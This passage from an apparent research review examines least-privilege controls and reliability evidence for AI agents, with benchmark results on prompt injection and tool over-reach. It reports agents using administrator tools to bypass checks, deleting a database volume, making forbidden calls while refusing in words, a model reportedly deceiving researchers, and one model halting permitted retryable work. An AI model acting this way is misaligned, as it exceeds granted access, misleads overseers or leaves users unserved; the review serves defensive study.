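The model might make a mistake in these updates, or an attacker might trick it. Progent therefore compares each new policy with the old one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a solver (a program that settles logical questions exactly) checks whether

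A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that the new policy P′ allows nothing that P did not. If so, Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise the update is an expansion and needs approval, as in step 2. Only 6% of updates in one set of tests were expansions.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) takes the calls an agent plans to make, works out which OAuth permissions contain which others, and searches for the least permissive set that covers every call. The user then approves that set. MiniScope keeps the reusable credentials to itself and forwards the agent's requests, so there is no token for the agent to find in a file. Zhu and colleagues report that this added 1 to 6% to response times. *Incomparable Minima* points out that they do not discuss whether the least permissive set is unique. If it is not, the user approves one of several possible sets without knowing about the others.

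Hiding tools is a simpler method. Surapani and colleagues describe AgenTRIM, which verifies each tool's interface in advance and then filters the agent's tools at every step. It could hide the retailer's deletion tool while the agent looks up an order and restore it only when a task called for it. Shi and colleagues tested a cruder filter, which picks the tools once, before the agent starts. It caused more tasks to fail and stopped fewer attacks than Progent, because it could only remove a tool completely or allow it with any arguments.

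*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes the design closest to the token for order 512. The agent proposes a call and declares its purpose. Software outside the model then checks, among other things, that the policy allows the action for that purpose, that the agent has the prerequisites, and that sensitive arguments come from a trusted source. If every check passes, the software signs a token for that action, resource and session. A gateway verifies the token before it forwards the call.

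In AgentCap's banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. The agent must also already hold a token for checking the balance. An agent can pass a token to a sub-agent, but never with more time or more uses than the agent has. The check on sources would catch the note about order 981 if the retailer had marked the comments box as untrusted.

Both teams tested their systems on AgentDojo, a set of banking, travel, Slack and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in what the agent reads. ASB and InjecAgent are similar benchmarks. The last column gives the drop, in percentage points, in the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

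| System | Model | Benchmark | Successful attacks, undefended | Successful attacks, defended | Harmless tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | Little or none |
| Progent | GPT-4o | ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% | Little or none |
| AgentCap | GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 |
| AgentCap | GPT-5.4 | AgentDojo | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 |
| AgentCap | GPT-4o | InjecAgent | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 |
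| AgentCap | GPT-5.4 | InjecAgent | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 |

The two teams disagree about how much Progent reduces the useful work an agent can do. When Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao reran it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the agent completed 66 of the 97 harmless tasks, compared with 76 under AgentCap and 79 with no defence. They attribute the drop to rules that allow only the argument values the model had foreseen, so that a legitimate call with any other value fails. This is plausible, but each figure comes from a single run, and AgentCap had an advantage. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao prepared its policies in advance, after reading the descriptions of the benchmark's tasks, which a retailer couldn't do with its customers' requests. Progent's model had to write a policy for each task as it arrived.

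In Progent's main tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the solver did not contribute to the fall in successful attacks to 1.0%. Most of that fall came from the first policy, which on its own reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

Such systems cannot stop some attacks. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), Progent checks only tool calls, so it does not protect against attacks on what the agent writes to the user. AgentCap has the same gap, which accounts for some of the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o.

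Human-written rules can also block legitimate work. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote a policy with eight permissions for a retailer's customer service agent, but its prerequisites conflicted with its forbidden combinations, so no agent could have obtained permission to delete a customer. Their checking software found the conflict, which the retailer might otherwise have discovered only when a customer asked it to close an account. According to *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026), narrow tokens also require software to manage them, complicate some workflows and leave the agent less autonomous. Surapani and colleagues would judge least-privilege systems on wrongly refused calls and the burden on users, as well as on attacks prevented.

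All these benchmarks involve an attacker, whereas the PocketOS deletion did not. A system like AgentCap might still have prevented the deletion, since no sensible policy for work in a test environment would allow it. But AgentCap's guarantee holds only if the agent can't bypass the gateway, and PocketOS's agent could have done so using its shell and a valid token stored in a file.

### Extra access that lapses

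A task may turn out to need more access than the agent has. Temporary elevation gives the agent the extra access for one task or one call, without adding to its standing permissions.

The simplest form of temporary access is a credential that expires. GitHub can already issue tokens that last an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions, as Parkinson and colleagues note. Railway's newer connection for agents also uses short-lived tokens, and the user chooses which projects they reach. Expiry mainly protects against someone finding an old token. An agent that can delete a database in nine seconds can still do serious damage within an hour. In one staged attack, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried a defence that limited only how long the agent's access lasted and how many calls it could make. The defence let eight calls through before the allowance ran out.

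Per-action step-up approval is narrower. The agent stops before a particular call, and a person or a classifier approves that call alone. If the retailer's agent needs to refund 300 dollars on order 640, the approval should cover only that order and amount. Zhou and Zhang describe such a system, called SUDP, which ties the user's approval to a standard description of the operation. A separate custodian holds the credential, checks the approval and carries out the matching operation, so the agent never has the credential.

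Extra access is only temporary if it expires automatically, because people forget to remove access they no longer need. Even then, access does not end instantly, because other systems may hold copies of a token and requests already on their way will still go through. The agent also keeps what it has read in its context, so if the retailer lets it look at a customer's payment history for ten minutes, the history may remain there long after the permission expires.

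Organisations also keep emergency access, often called "break-glass" access. This is a powerful login that staff can use without waiting for approval, but using it sets off an alert and someone reviews its use afterwards. With an agent, the hard part is deciding who may declare the emergency. PocketOS's agent treated a mismatched credential as reason enough to delete a volume, and an attacker who wants an agent to have more access can write that the site is down. So the declaration should come from a person, or from monitoring software that the agent cannot influence. The retailer could also prepare a few emergency powers that are easy to reverse, such as pausing refunds or restoring yesterday's version of the website, which would be much safer than handing over an administrator's login.

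### Putting a price on access

Most of these controls don't show an agent's planning model that it lacks access to something until it requests that access. The model cannot compare the access that different plans would require, and agents often choose more powerful tools than they need. Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic least privilege", which shows the planner a price for each access before it chooses.

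The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions, which cost nothing. Its owner sets an outer limit on what it can request. Within that limit, every extra permission has a weight *w*, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The agent pays for as long as it holds the permissions:

cost per minute = *s* × Σ *h* *w*,

where the sum runs over all the extra permissions. The factor *h* starts at 1 and increases when the agent makes many requests in a short time.

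The factor *s* increases as the agent comes closer to a forbidden combination. Parkinson and colleagues use an existing rule that an agent must not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside in one session. An agent with all three could read a planted instruction, collect private data and send it away. If φ is the share of the combination already present, then *s* = 1/(1 − φ), which is 1.5 with one element present and 3 with two. The software always refuses the third.

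The agent pays for permissions from a budget that refills over time. Each permission also has a time limit, which in the paper's example is 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. The agent can return a permission early to save money, and if the budget runs out, the software withdraws all permissions above the baseline. The agent can ask its owner for more.

Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding agent repairing a failing build. It already reads public bug reports, which count as untrusted input, so it is charged 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute to read the code. Writing to a public repository opens a channel to the outside, so the charge for reading and writing together is (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. An agent that requested both for 20 minutes would be charged 240 units. One that first reads for six minutes to find the fault, then adds write access for six minutes and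 returns both, is charged 93 units and holds write access for less than a third of the time.

In another simulated task, the agent reads a planted instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. It gains access to eight private repositories, one a minute, before reaching its limit. Its owner then receives a single request covering 22 repositories, though the task was to summarize bug reports. The software blocks the agent's attempt to publish because the session already combines untrusted input with private data. It blocks another attempt after the agent has lost access to the repositories, because their contents may still be in the agent's context.

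The ban on the combination prevented that theft. The budget only limited how much private code the agent could hold and for how long, and it did so loosely. The budget in the example holds 600 units and refills at 5 a minute, so an agent can use at most 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 units in an hour without its owner's approval. If neither multiplier applied, that would cover write access to five repositories for the whole hour. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a leak takes only seconds. They recommend that an owner either forbid irreversible actions or require approval for each one, as the retailer does with deletions.

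The ban also blocks legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public repository, unless the owner makes an exception.

These examples come from a short simulation whose parameters Parkinson and colleagues chose for illustration. They don't show whether a real planner would respond to prices. It might ignore them, or save its budget and leave the task unfinished. Instructing the agent to prefer the least powerful tool might work equally well, and the researchers propose a comparison that would include such an instruction.

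Planners can use information about the rules they work under. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES, a defence that labels all data as trusted or untrusted. FIDES puts untrusted text in sealed variables, which the planner can pass to tools without reading. If the planner opens one, a person has to approve its later consequential actions. Prudentia tells the planner about these rules, which FIDES does not. Before opening a variable, the planner is supposed to explain why it must and list the calls it will make next. The planner can also ask the user to endorse the text. If an email contains ten jobs, the user can then approve the email once instead of approving ten actions.

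To measure the benefit, Kolluri and colleagues count human interventions in two ways. *HITL load* (for "human in the loop") is the total number of interventions across all the tasks an agent completes. *TCR@k*, the task completion rate with at most *k* interventions, is

TCR@k = (tasks completed with *k* or fewer interventions) / (all tasks).

Suppose the retailer's agent attempts ten tasks. It completes five alone, two with one approval each and one with four approvals, and it fails the other two. Its HITL load is 2 + 4 = 6. Its TCR@0 is 50%, its TCR@1 is 70%, and with unlimited approvals its completion rate is 80%.

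On AgentDojo, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the planner, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without help. Adding labels and policy checks raised this to 35.5%, FIDES reached 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%. With o4-mini, Prudentia reduced the human-in-the-loop (HITL) load from FIDES's 36.8 to 19.2, but it also completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% against 75.7%. An agent can lower its HITL load by failing more often, but that explains little of the difference here, because FIDES needed 1.85 times as many interventions per completed task as Prudentia.

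Prudentia needed no interventions on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use web browsers. But the tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, which an agent can do without reading untrusted text.

Kolluri and colleagues assume that people approve the right things. Endorsement makes a wrong approval more harmful, because mistakenly approving one doctored email would release all ten actions. They also acknowledge that their checks can replace approval only as a defence against attacks. If the retailer's agent misreads the checkout code and writes a faulty repair, the merge can comply with every policy and so need no approval. A person should therefore still merge the code.

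## Whether reliability differs from one action to another

The retailer keeps a person involved in merges because its agent got 9% of them wrong, compared with fewer than one in a thousand small refunds. Premise 2 is that real agents' reliability also differs between actions, by enough that a single verdict on an agent can mislead. Testing this premise requires a definition of reliability that includes more than the share of calls that turn out right.

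### Consistency, rewording and severity

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) take their definition of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They measure whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task (consistency), whether it copes with rewording and technical faults (robustness), whether its stated confidence matches its results (predictability), and how much harm it does when it breaks a rule (safety).

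To measure consistency, they run every task several times. If *p* is the share of runs of one task that succeed, then

consistency = average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)².

A task's consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of runs. One always completes the same eight tasks out of ten and always fails the other two, so its consistency is 1. The other succeeds four times in five on every task, so its consistency is 0.6² = 0.36. The retailer could give the first agent permission for the eight tasks it can do and withhold the other two. Withholding particular tasks from the second agent wouldn't raise its success rate, because it fails equally often on all of them.

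Robustness to rewording is the agent's accuracy on reworded requests divided by its accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1. A customer may write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", and the agent should do the same thing either way. For safety, an AI judge grades the severity of each violation as 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity in those tasks).

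An agent that commits minor violations in 10% of tasks scores 1 − 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.975. An agent that commits severe violations in 2.5% of tasks gets the same score, though it might worry the retailer far more. An operator should look separately at how often violations occur and how severe they are. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because averaging it with the other measures would hide rare disasters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise describes most agent failures as benign and a few as catastrophic.

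Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Most models handled technical faults well, such as a tool timing out, but many still did worse when instructions were reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to do the same task.

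### Refunds and cancellations

One of their two benchmarks was τ-bench ("tau-bench"), in which an agent serves a simulated customer and can issue refunds, change bookings and process cancellations. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. The AI judge checked whether the agent made unauthorised changes, charged or refunded the wrong amount, failed to verify the customer's identity, or let the customer persuade it to ignore a policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

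This supports premise 2, since an agent that reliably checks identities may still get amounts wrong. But 26 tasks is a small sample, and the counts aren't adjusted for how often each rule applied. An agent has more chances to break a rule about amounts if most of its tasks involve money.

Leaderboards don't show how reliability differs between actions. AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* (2026), an index of published scores, ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first in August with 91.9%. That score combines refunds, cancellations and all other requests from the retail customers. Sierra, which maintains the benchmark, has also corrected many of the original tasks, so older and newer scores may not be comparable.

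The benchmark's own measure of consistency is pass^*k*, which systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* defines as an agent's chance of completing a task on all of *k* separate attempts. An agent with a 91.9% chance of success on every task would succeed four times in a row on about 71% of them.

Real agents are more likely to succeed at some tasks than others. When Sierra released a harder banking test in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of tasks on the first try and 9.3% four times in a row. If its chance of passing had been the same on every task, the second figure would have been about 0.4%. GPT-5.2 must therefore have been dependable on a small group of tasks and very poor at many others. Action-level permission depends on reliability varying like this, although the dependable tasks may not all involve the same action. Success also varied with the type of work. Leading models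 were already passing more than 80% of Sierra's retail, airline and telecom tasks, but the best score in banking was only about 40% even when the agent received the relevant documents directly.

### Choosing a more powerful tool than the task needs

An agent can complete a task and still use far more power than it should. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark for measuring this. Each of its 544 scenarios gives the agent a task, three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege tools. Two AI judges and human reviewers checked that each tool can complete the task alone, so the agent never needs a higher-privilege one.

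The first call to each lower-privilege tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call succeeds. The higher-privilege tools work the first time. The agent has five turns. It over-reaches if it uses a higher-privilege tool before it has tried all three lower-privilege ones.

In one scenario, a user asked the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The model Qwen3-4B called an ordinary enrolment tool, which returned an error and a request to retry. The model then used an administrator's tool that forced the enrolment through and bypassed the usual checks, instead of retrying or using one of the two ordinary tools it hadn't tried. PocketOS's agent similarly responded to a mismatched credential by deleting a volume.

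Six of the eleven models over-reached in more than 30% of scenarios. Overall rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B. The table shows how the rate varied by domain and by type of risk for three of the models.

| Kind of scenario | Scenarios | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Domain** | | | | |
| Business | 76 | 0.0% | 9.2% | 36.8% |
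| Coding | 67 | 6.0% | 13.4% | 26.9% |
| Databases | 83 | 1.2% | 9.6% | 30.1% |
| Education | 72 | 0.0% | 6.9% | 33.3% |
| Government | 63 | 3.2% | 4.8% | 33.3% |
| Healthcare | 65 | 1.5% | 3.1% | 29.2% |
| Infrastructure | 56 | 7.1% | 14.3% | 37.5% |
| Media | 62 | 3.2% | 17.7% | 40.3% |
| **Risk** | | | | |
| Using administrator rights | 139 | 3.6% | 14.4% | 42.4% |
| Exposing too much data | 99 | 1.0% | 10.1% | 31.3% |
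| Skipping a check or approval | 116 | 0.9% | 5.2% | 45.7% |
| Affecting too many users or systems | 99 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 13.1% |
| Making a lasting change needlessly | 91 | 6.6% | 16.5% | 27.5% |

GPT-5.2 was eight times as likely to over-reach when the risk was making a needlessly lasting change as when the risk was affecting too many users or systems. If its true rate were the same for all five risks, chance would produce differences this large less than once in 500 samples. The evidence that its rate differs between domains is weaker, because chance alone would produce differences as large as those observed about one time in twelve.

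The models also have different weaknesses. Qwen3.5-397B over-reached most often by skipping checks, which GPT-5.2 seldom did. These differences support premise 2 better than the size of the gaps does. An operator needs evidence about its own agent, because a general list of actions to restrict would work only if every model had trouble with the same ones.

Tool errors caused most of the over-reaching. GPT-5.2 over-reached in 53 scenarios. It chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in 5 of them, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. If every tool had worked, its measured rate might have been below 1% instead of 9.7%.

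### Showing the agent each tool's privilege

Charging an agent for access, as the previous section describes, works only if the model planning the task responds to the price. In October, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler version of this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They ran all 544 scenarios on eight models, adding a label such as "Privilege: administer, cost 9/10" to each tool's description. The agent paid nothing and could ignore the label.

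The privilege labels reduced over-reaching by up to 19.3 percentage points, from 38.4% to 19.1% for Qwen3.5-397B. Labels that gave each tool's typical response time did not significantly reduce over-reaching for any model, so the reduction came from the information about privilege.

However, most models only delayed their use of powerful tools. ToolPrivBench stops counting over-reach once the agent has tried each lower-privilege tool, even though a second call to any of them would succeed. With labels, Qwen3.5-397B often tried all three lower-privilege tools, got an error from each and then used a higher-privilege one. These delayed cases rose by 15.1 points, which offset most of the improvement. The benchmark's measure can therefore be far too lenient. Without labels, Kimi K2.5 over-reached in 18.0% of scenarios by that measure, but used a higher-privilege tool at some point in 87.3%.

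Labels worked better alongside an instruction to use the least privilege necessary and to retry tools at the same level. With both the labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of scenarios without using a higher-privilege tool, up from 18.8% with neither.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely over-reached, but it completed only 19.9% of scenarios when given neither labels nor the instruction. It usually tried each lower-privilege tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. The retailer might welcome this caution when the agent is deleting accounts. With refunds, customers would go unpaid whenever the payment system had a brief fault. The same habit can therefore make an agent suitable for one action and unsuitable for another.

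Llama-3.1-8B over-reached in 55.9% of scenarios in the original study but only 12.9% in the follow-up. It often responded to an error by calling a tool that did not exist. The two studies used different set-ups, and a retailer's would differ from both, so the retailer should not rely on a published rate for its own agent.

### Refusing in words and acting through tools

Most safety tests examine what a model writes. If a model that behaved well in writing also behaved well when calling tools, testing its answers would provide much of the evidence needed to decide all its permissions.

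In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matched versions of the same harmful requests, in plain chat and with tools available. Of the requests each model refused in chat, the share that led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Refusal therefore carried over in most cases for four of the five models. But Command R's figure makes it look more reliable than it is, because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and all of those calls were unsafe. The versions with tools also mentioned the tools by name, so the wording may account for part of the difference between chat and tool use.

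A model can even refuse and act in the same interaction. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six leading models on requests for forbidden actions, such as retrieving patients' records. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in writing 266 times but also made a forbidden call in 211 of those cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 7.2% of its written refusals. A system prompt that stressed safety reduced these contradictions for most models, but 219 remained across the six. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested seven open-weight models and found that 33.6% of harmful calls came with a written refusal in the same turn, so anyone reviewing only the text would have counted those responses as safe.

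*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the models still seem to recognise the harm when tools are present but apply a different threshold for refusing. Much of the change appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone instructs the model to act. Gupta and colleagues measured an internal pattern associated with refusal and found it weaker with tools in four of their five models. In most of the models, restoring the pattern to its chat level prevented only a minority of unsafe tool calls, mainly by stopping the model from using tools at all.

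Training models to refuse harmful requests doesn't necessarily make them choose tools more carefully. Yang and colleagues tested this with AgentAlign, which trains agents to refuse harmful tasks. It raised Ministral-8B's refusal rate on such tasks from 0% to 79.5%, but the model's over-reach rate on ToolPrivBench fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, over-reach rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at tool choice worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's over-reach rate to 27.0% with little loss of general ability.

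Other kinds of training do carry over. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which reduced the models' own misbehaviour to about zero in a test of fictional dilemmas. *Before Retrieval Begins* also found that training on written refusals sometimes reduced harmful tool calls, though in one small model it reduced legitimate calls too. A model's written answers are therefore some evidence of how it will act, but the retailer still needs to test the calls themselves.

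### How much depends on the model

The results from ToolPrivBench also support the rival view. Over-reach varied much more between models than between kinds of action. In the follow-up, the models' rates ranged from 1.5% to 63.4%, while the averages for the eight domains ranged only from 24% to 32%. In the original study, Claude's worst result in any category was 7.1% and Qwen3.5-397B's best was 13.1%. An operator worried about over-reach would reduce it more by switching from Qwen to Claude than by restricting Qwen to its best category.

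Differences between actions affect permissions, though, only when an agent's failure rate is acceptable for some actions and too high for others. Suppose an operator will accept over-reach in 10% of cases. Claude passes in every category, and seven of the other ten models fail in every category, so one verdict is enough for each of these eight. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Flash pass in some categories and fail in others. If the operator accepts only 5%, Claude passes in business but fails in infrastructure, so a single verdict would be wrong for one of the two. Separate evidence is thus most useful for agents whose failure rates are near the operator's limit, and a good model may be near it for actions where the operator can tolerate very few failures.

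Cartagena and Teixeira's results favour premise 2 more clearly. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 98% of runs about employment but only 49% of those about IT infrastructure. The other five models' overall rates ranged only from 21% to 33%, but their combined rate ranged from 11% in education to 48% in employment. Some of this variation may come from the test's design, because each domain had its own tools and its own definition of a forbidden call.

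Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs overall, far more than the other models, but it made no tool calls at all in 74% of runs. In runs where a model did call a tool, each of the six avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira therefore attribute Claude's result mainly to avoiding tools rather than to better judgement about which calls to make. That seems too harsh, because the requests were for forbidden actions and doing nothing was often the right response.

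A model's results also depend on the software that connects it to its tools. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how well agent benchmarks rank what they test, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across nine benchmarks, rankings of complete agents, meaning a model together with its software, scored between 0.935 and 0.994. Rankings of the models alone scored between 0.148 and 0.841, because different software could change which model ranked higher. Adding tasks would hardly help. On the benchmark with the lowest score, an unlimited number of tasks would raise it only from 0.148 to 0.153.

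*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) tested 432 combinations of settings and tasks, five times each. The information an agent received about its task affected its score more than the choice of model did, and about 54% of the variation in scores was noise between identical runs. The retailer should therefore test the complete agent it intends to use, and test it repeatedly.

### What each level of testing can catch

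In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model. OpenAI said the model fell short on safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help.

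Judging the model as a whole was right, because a model that deceives its testers undermines the evidence for every permission. OpenAI could also stop the model for every customer at once. Without that, each retailer would have had to discover the problem for itself, perhaps after the agent had done damage.

Whole-model testing suits faults like these, which can affect any task. It can't predict that 9% of the retailer's merges will go wrong, because that depends on the retailer's code and the tools it gives the agent. Testing each action class would reveal the bad merges, but could easily miss a tendency to deceive that appears only when the agent has something to hide.

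The retailer needs both kinds of testing, and it should make some tools fail on purpose during its trial. If all 4,000 small refunds went through at the first attempt, the retailer has seen only how the agent behaves when the payment system works, and doesn't know whether the agent would retry a failed refund or look for an administrator's login.

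## How much evidence a permission needs

The retailer's agent got 3 of 4,000 small refunds wrong and none of 60 deletions, but even a careless agent could make 60 deletions without an error by luck. Premise 3 is that an operator can gather enough evidence on an action without too great a burden. To judge that burden, the operator first has to know how much evidence is enough.

### The length of a clean run

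A clean run is an unbroken series of uses with no recorded failure. If an agent fails at a rate ε, and each use is independent of the others, its chance of getting through *N* uses cleanly is (1 − ε)^*N*. The operator sets ε to the highest failure rate it will tolerate, then picks *N* so that an agent failing at that rate would have only a small chance, δ, of a clean run:

(1 − ε)^*N* = δ, so *N* = ln δ / ln(1 − ε), rounded up.

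An agent worse than the limit would have an even smaller chance. Taneja and Weber, who derive their thresholds this way, set δ at 0.05, which gives 95% confidence. A limit of 10% then requires 29 clean uses, a limit of 5% requires 59, 2% requires 149 and 0.5% requires 598. When the limit is low, dividing 3 by it gives nearly the same answer.

The formula also works in reverse, from a number of clean uses to the failure rates they rule out. A common rule lets an agent act alone after ten clean approvals. At 95% confidence, ten clean uses rule out only failure rates above 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 25.9%. An agent that fails about a quarter of the time would still get through ten uses cleanly one time in twenty. The 25.9% is not the chance that the eleventh use will fail. The observed failure rate is zero, and someone who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would put that chance at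 1/12, or 8.3%. Taneja and Weber object that after only ten uses, a flawless agent can look the same as one that gets every fourth use wrong. They acknowledge that their own product still ships with a threshold of ten for every class that can run unattended.

The retailer's sixty clean deletions leave rates up to 4.9% unexcluded. If only five of them removed real customers, the figure is 45%.

### Pricing a wrong refund

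The retailer can work out its tolerable failure rate from what a mistake costs. Suppose a clerk paid 30 dollars an hour takes half a minute to check a refund, so that each check costs 25 cents. A wrong refund under 50 dollars loses the retailer at most 50 dollars. Checking pays for itself only if it saves more than 25 cents per refund on average, so the break-even failure rate is

ε = 0.25 / 50 = 0.5%,

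and the retailer needs *N* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 = 597.6, or 598 clean refunds.

This assumes that the clerk catches every mistake. A clerk who misses half of them saves the retailer half as much, which doubles the tolerable error rate to 1% and cuts the required clean run to 299.

Real agents do make mistakes, and one failure needn't sink the application. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report on self-driving cars, give the version of the formula that allows for failures. With one failure permitted, *N* must be large enough that

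(1 − ε)^*N* + *N*ε(1 − ε)^(*N*−1) ≤ δ.

At 0.5%, that takes 947 refunds. One mistake therefore costs the retailer another 349 checks.

If the retailer wants to allow one failure, it has to decide that before the trial starts. If it plans for 598 refunds, sees a mistake and only then extends the trial to 947, the agent has two chances to pass. An agent that fails exactly 0.5% of the time would then pass about 7.6% of the time, instead of 5%. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which covers agents that propose changes to themselves, allows extra sampling only if it was planned in advance or the statistical method permits repeated looks at the data.

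A cap on refund size changes the calculation more than anything else, because it limits what a mistake can cost.

| Largest refund allowed | Tolerable failure rate | Uses needed, no failures | Uses needed, one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dollars | 2.5% | 119 | 188 |
| 50 dollars | 0.5% | 598 | 947 |
| 500 dollars | 0.05% | 5,990 | 9,486 |

The agent's record on refunds under 50 dollars passes easily, since 3 failures in 4,000 rule out a failure rate above about 0.19%. Its 900 refunds between 50 and 500 dollars are too few to justify permission for that whole range. Even if every one had been right, they would support a cap of only about 75 dollars.

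*Evidence-Governed Adoption* also distinguishes rejected candidates from inconclusive ones, although neither goes ahead. If the retailer accepts a 2% failure rate for merges, the limit Taneja and Weber propose for ordinary merges, then 18 failures in 200 are enough to reject the agent for that task, because they rule out any rate below 5%. The evidence on deletions is inconclusive. A person stays involved in both tasks, but the retailer needs a better agent for merges and more trials for deletions.

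### Correlated uses, many permissions and long periods

The formula treats every use as an independent test of the agent. But as Taneja and Weber point out, an agent's repeated actions on one resource resemble each other, so *N* is a minimum. If 500 of the 598 refunds were for the same recalled kettle, they mostly show that the agent can refund that kettle. The retailer learns more from refunds spread over different products, seasons and kinds of complaint, even if there are fewer of them.

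Error also accumulates when an operator judges many permissions at once. Each grant carries a 5% risk, so Taneja and Weber expect about 5 wrong grants among 100 separate records, with a 99.4% chance of at least one. These figures are close to a worst case because they assume that all 100 records belong to agents that fail right at the limit. A grant to an agent far below the limit can't be wrong. An operator who wants protection can divide the 5% among the records. For 100 records, δ falls to 0.0005 and the clean run required for a 2% limit rises from 149 to 377. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* takes this approach, with one ceiling on the chance of any false acceptance in a series of tests.

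A low failure rate per use can still add up to many failures. Taneja and Weber calculate that at a 0.5% failure rate, 1,000 unattended uses would produce five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one. That is acceptable for small refunds, since five wrong refunds cost at most 250 dollars, the same as checking all 1,000. Wrongly deleting five customers would be more serious, so for deletions the retailer should start from the total number of failures it can accept. For a 95% chance of no wrong deletions in 1,000, it needs a failure rate of about 0.005%, which takes about 58,400 error-free deletions to show.

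### Starting again after a failure

In Taneja and Weber's scheme, any rejection sets the count back to zero, so the agent needs *N* clean uses in a row. If each use is clean with probability *p*, the expected number of uses before that happens is

(1 − *p*^*N*) / ((1 − *p*)*p*^*N*).

With a 2% limit, this raises the expected number of approvals from 149 to 965. For generic shell commands, with a 5% limit, the expected number is 392. In their live test, that would have meant installing about 143 skills before the prompts stopped. They conclude that several hundred approvals, spread over months, may be tolerable for frequent, low-stakes actions, but not for anything rarer.

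These figures are for an agent that fails exactly as often as the operator will tolerate. An agent that fails less often earns the permission much sooner, as the last column shows.

| Tolerable failure rate | Clean run | Expected uses if the agent fails at that rate | Expected uses if it fails a tenth as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 202 | 34 |
| 5% | 59 | 392 | 69 |
| 2% | 149 | 965 | 174 |
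| 0.5% | 598 | 3,807 | 697 |

So the reset rule burdens good agents less than Taneja and Weber suggest. But it is also less safe than it looks, because the 5% risk applies to a single attempt and the rule allows any number of attempts. An agent that fails 4% of the time, twice the limit in the third row, would still eventually complete 149 clean uses in a row, after about 10,900 uses on average.

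A Bayesian method instead keeps all earlier results in the record. The operator starts with a probability distribution for the failure rate, updates it after every use, and grants the permission once there is at least a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit. If the operator starts by treating all rates as equally likely, the distribution after *n* uses with *k* failures is a Beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k* + 1. At a 2% limit, the agent needs 148 uses with no failures, or 235 with one, to get the permission.

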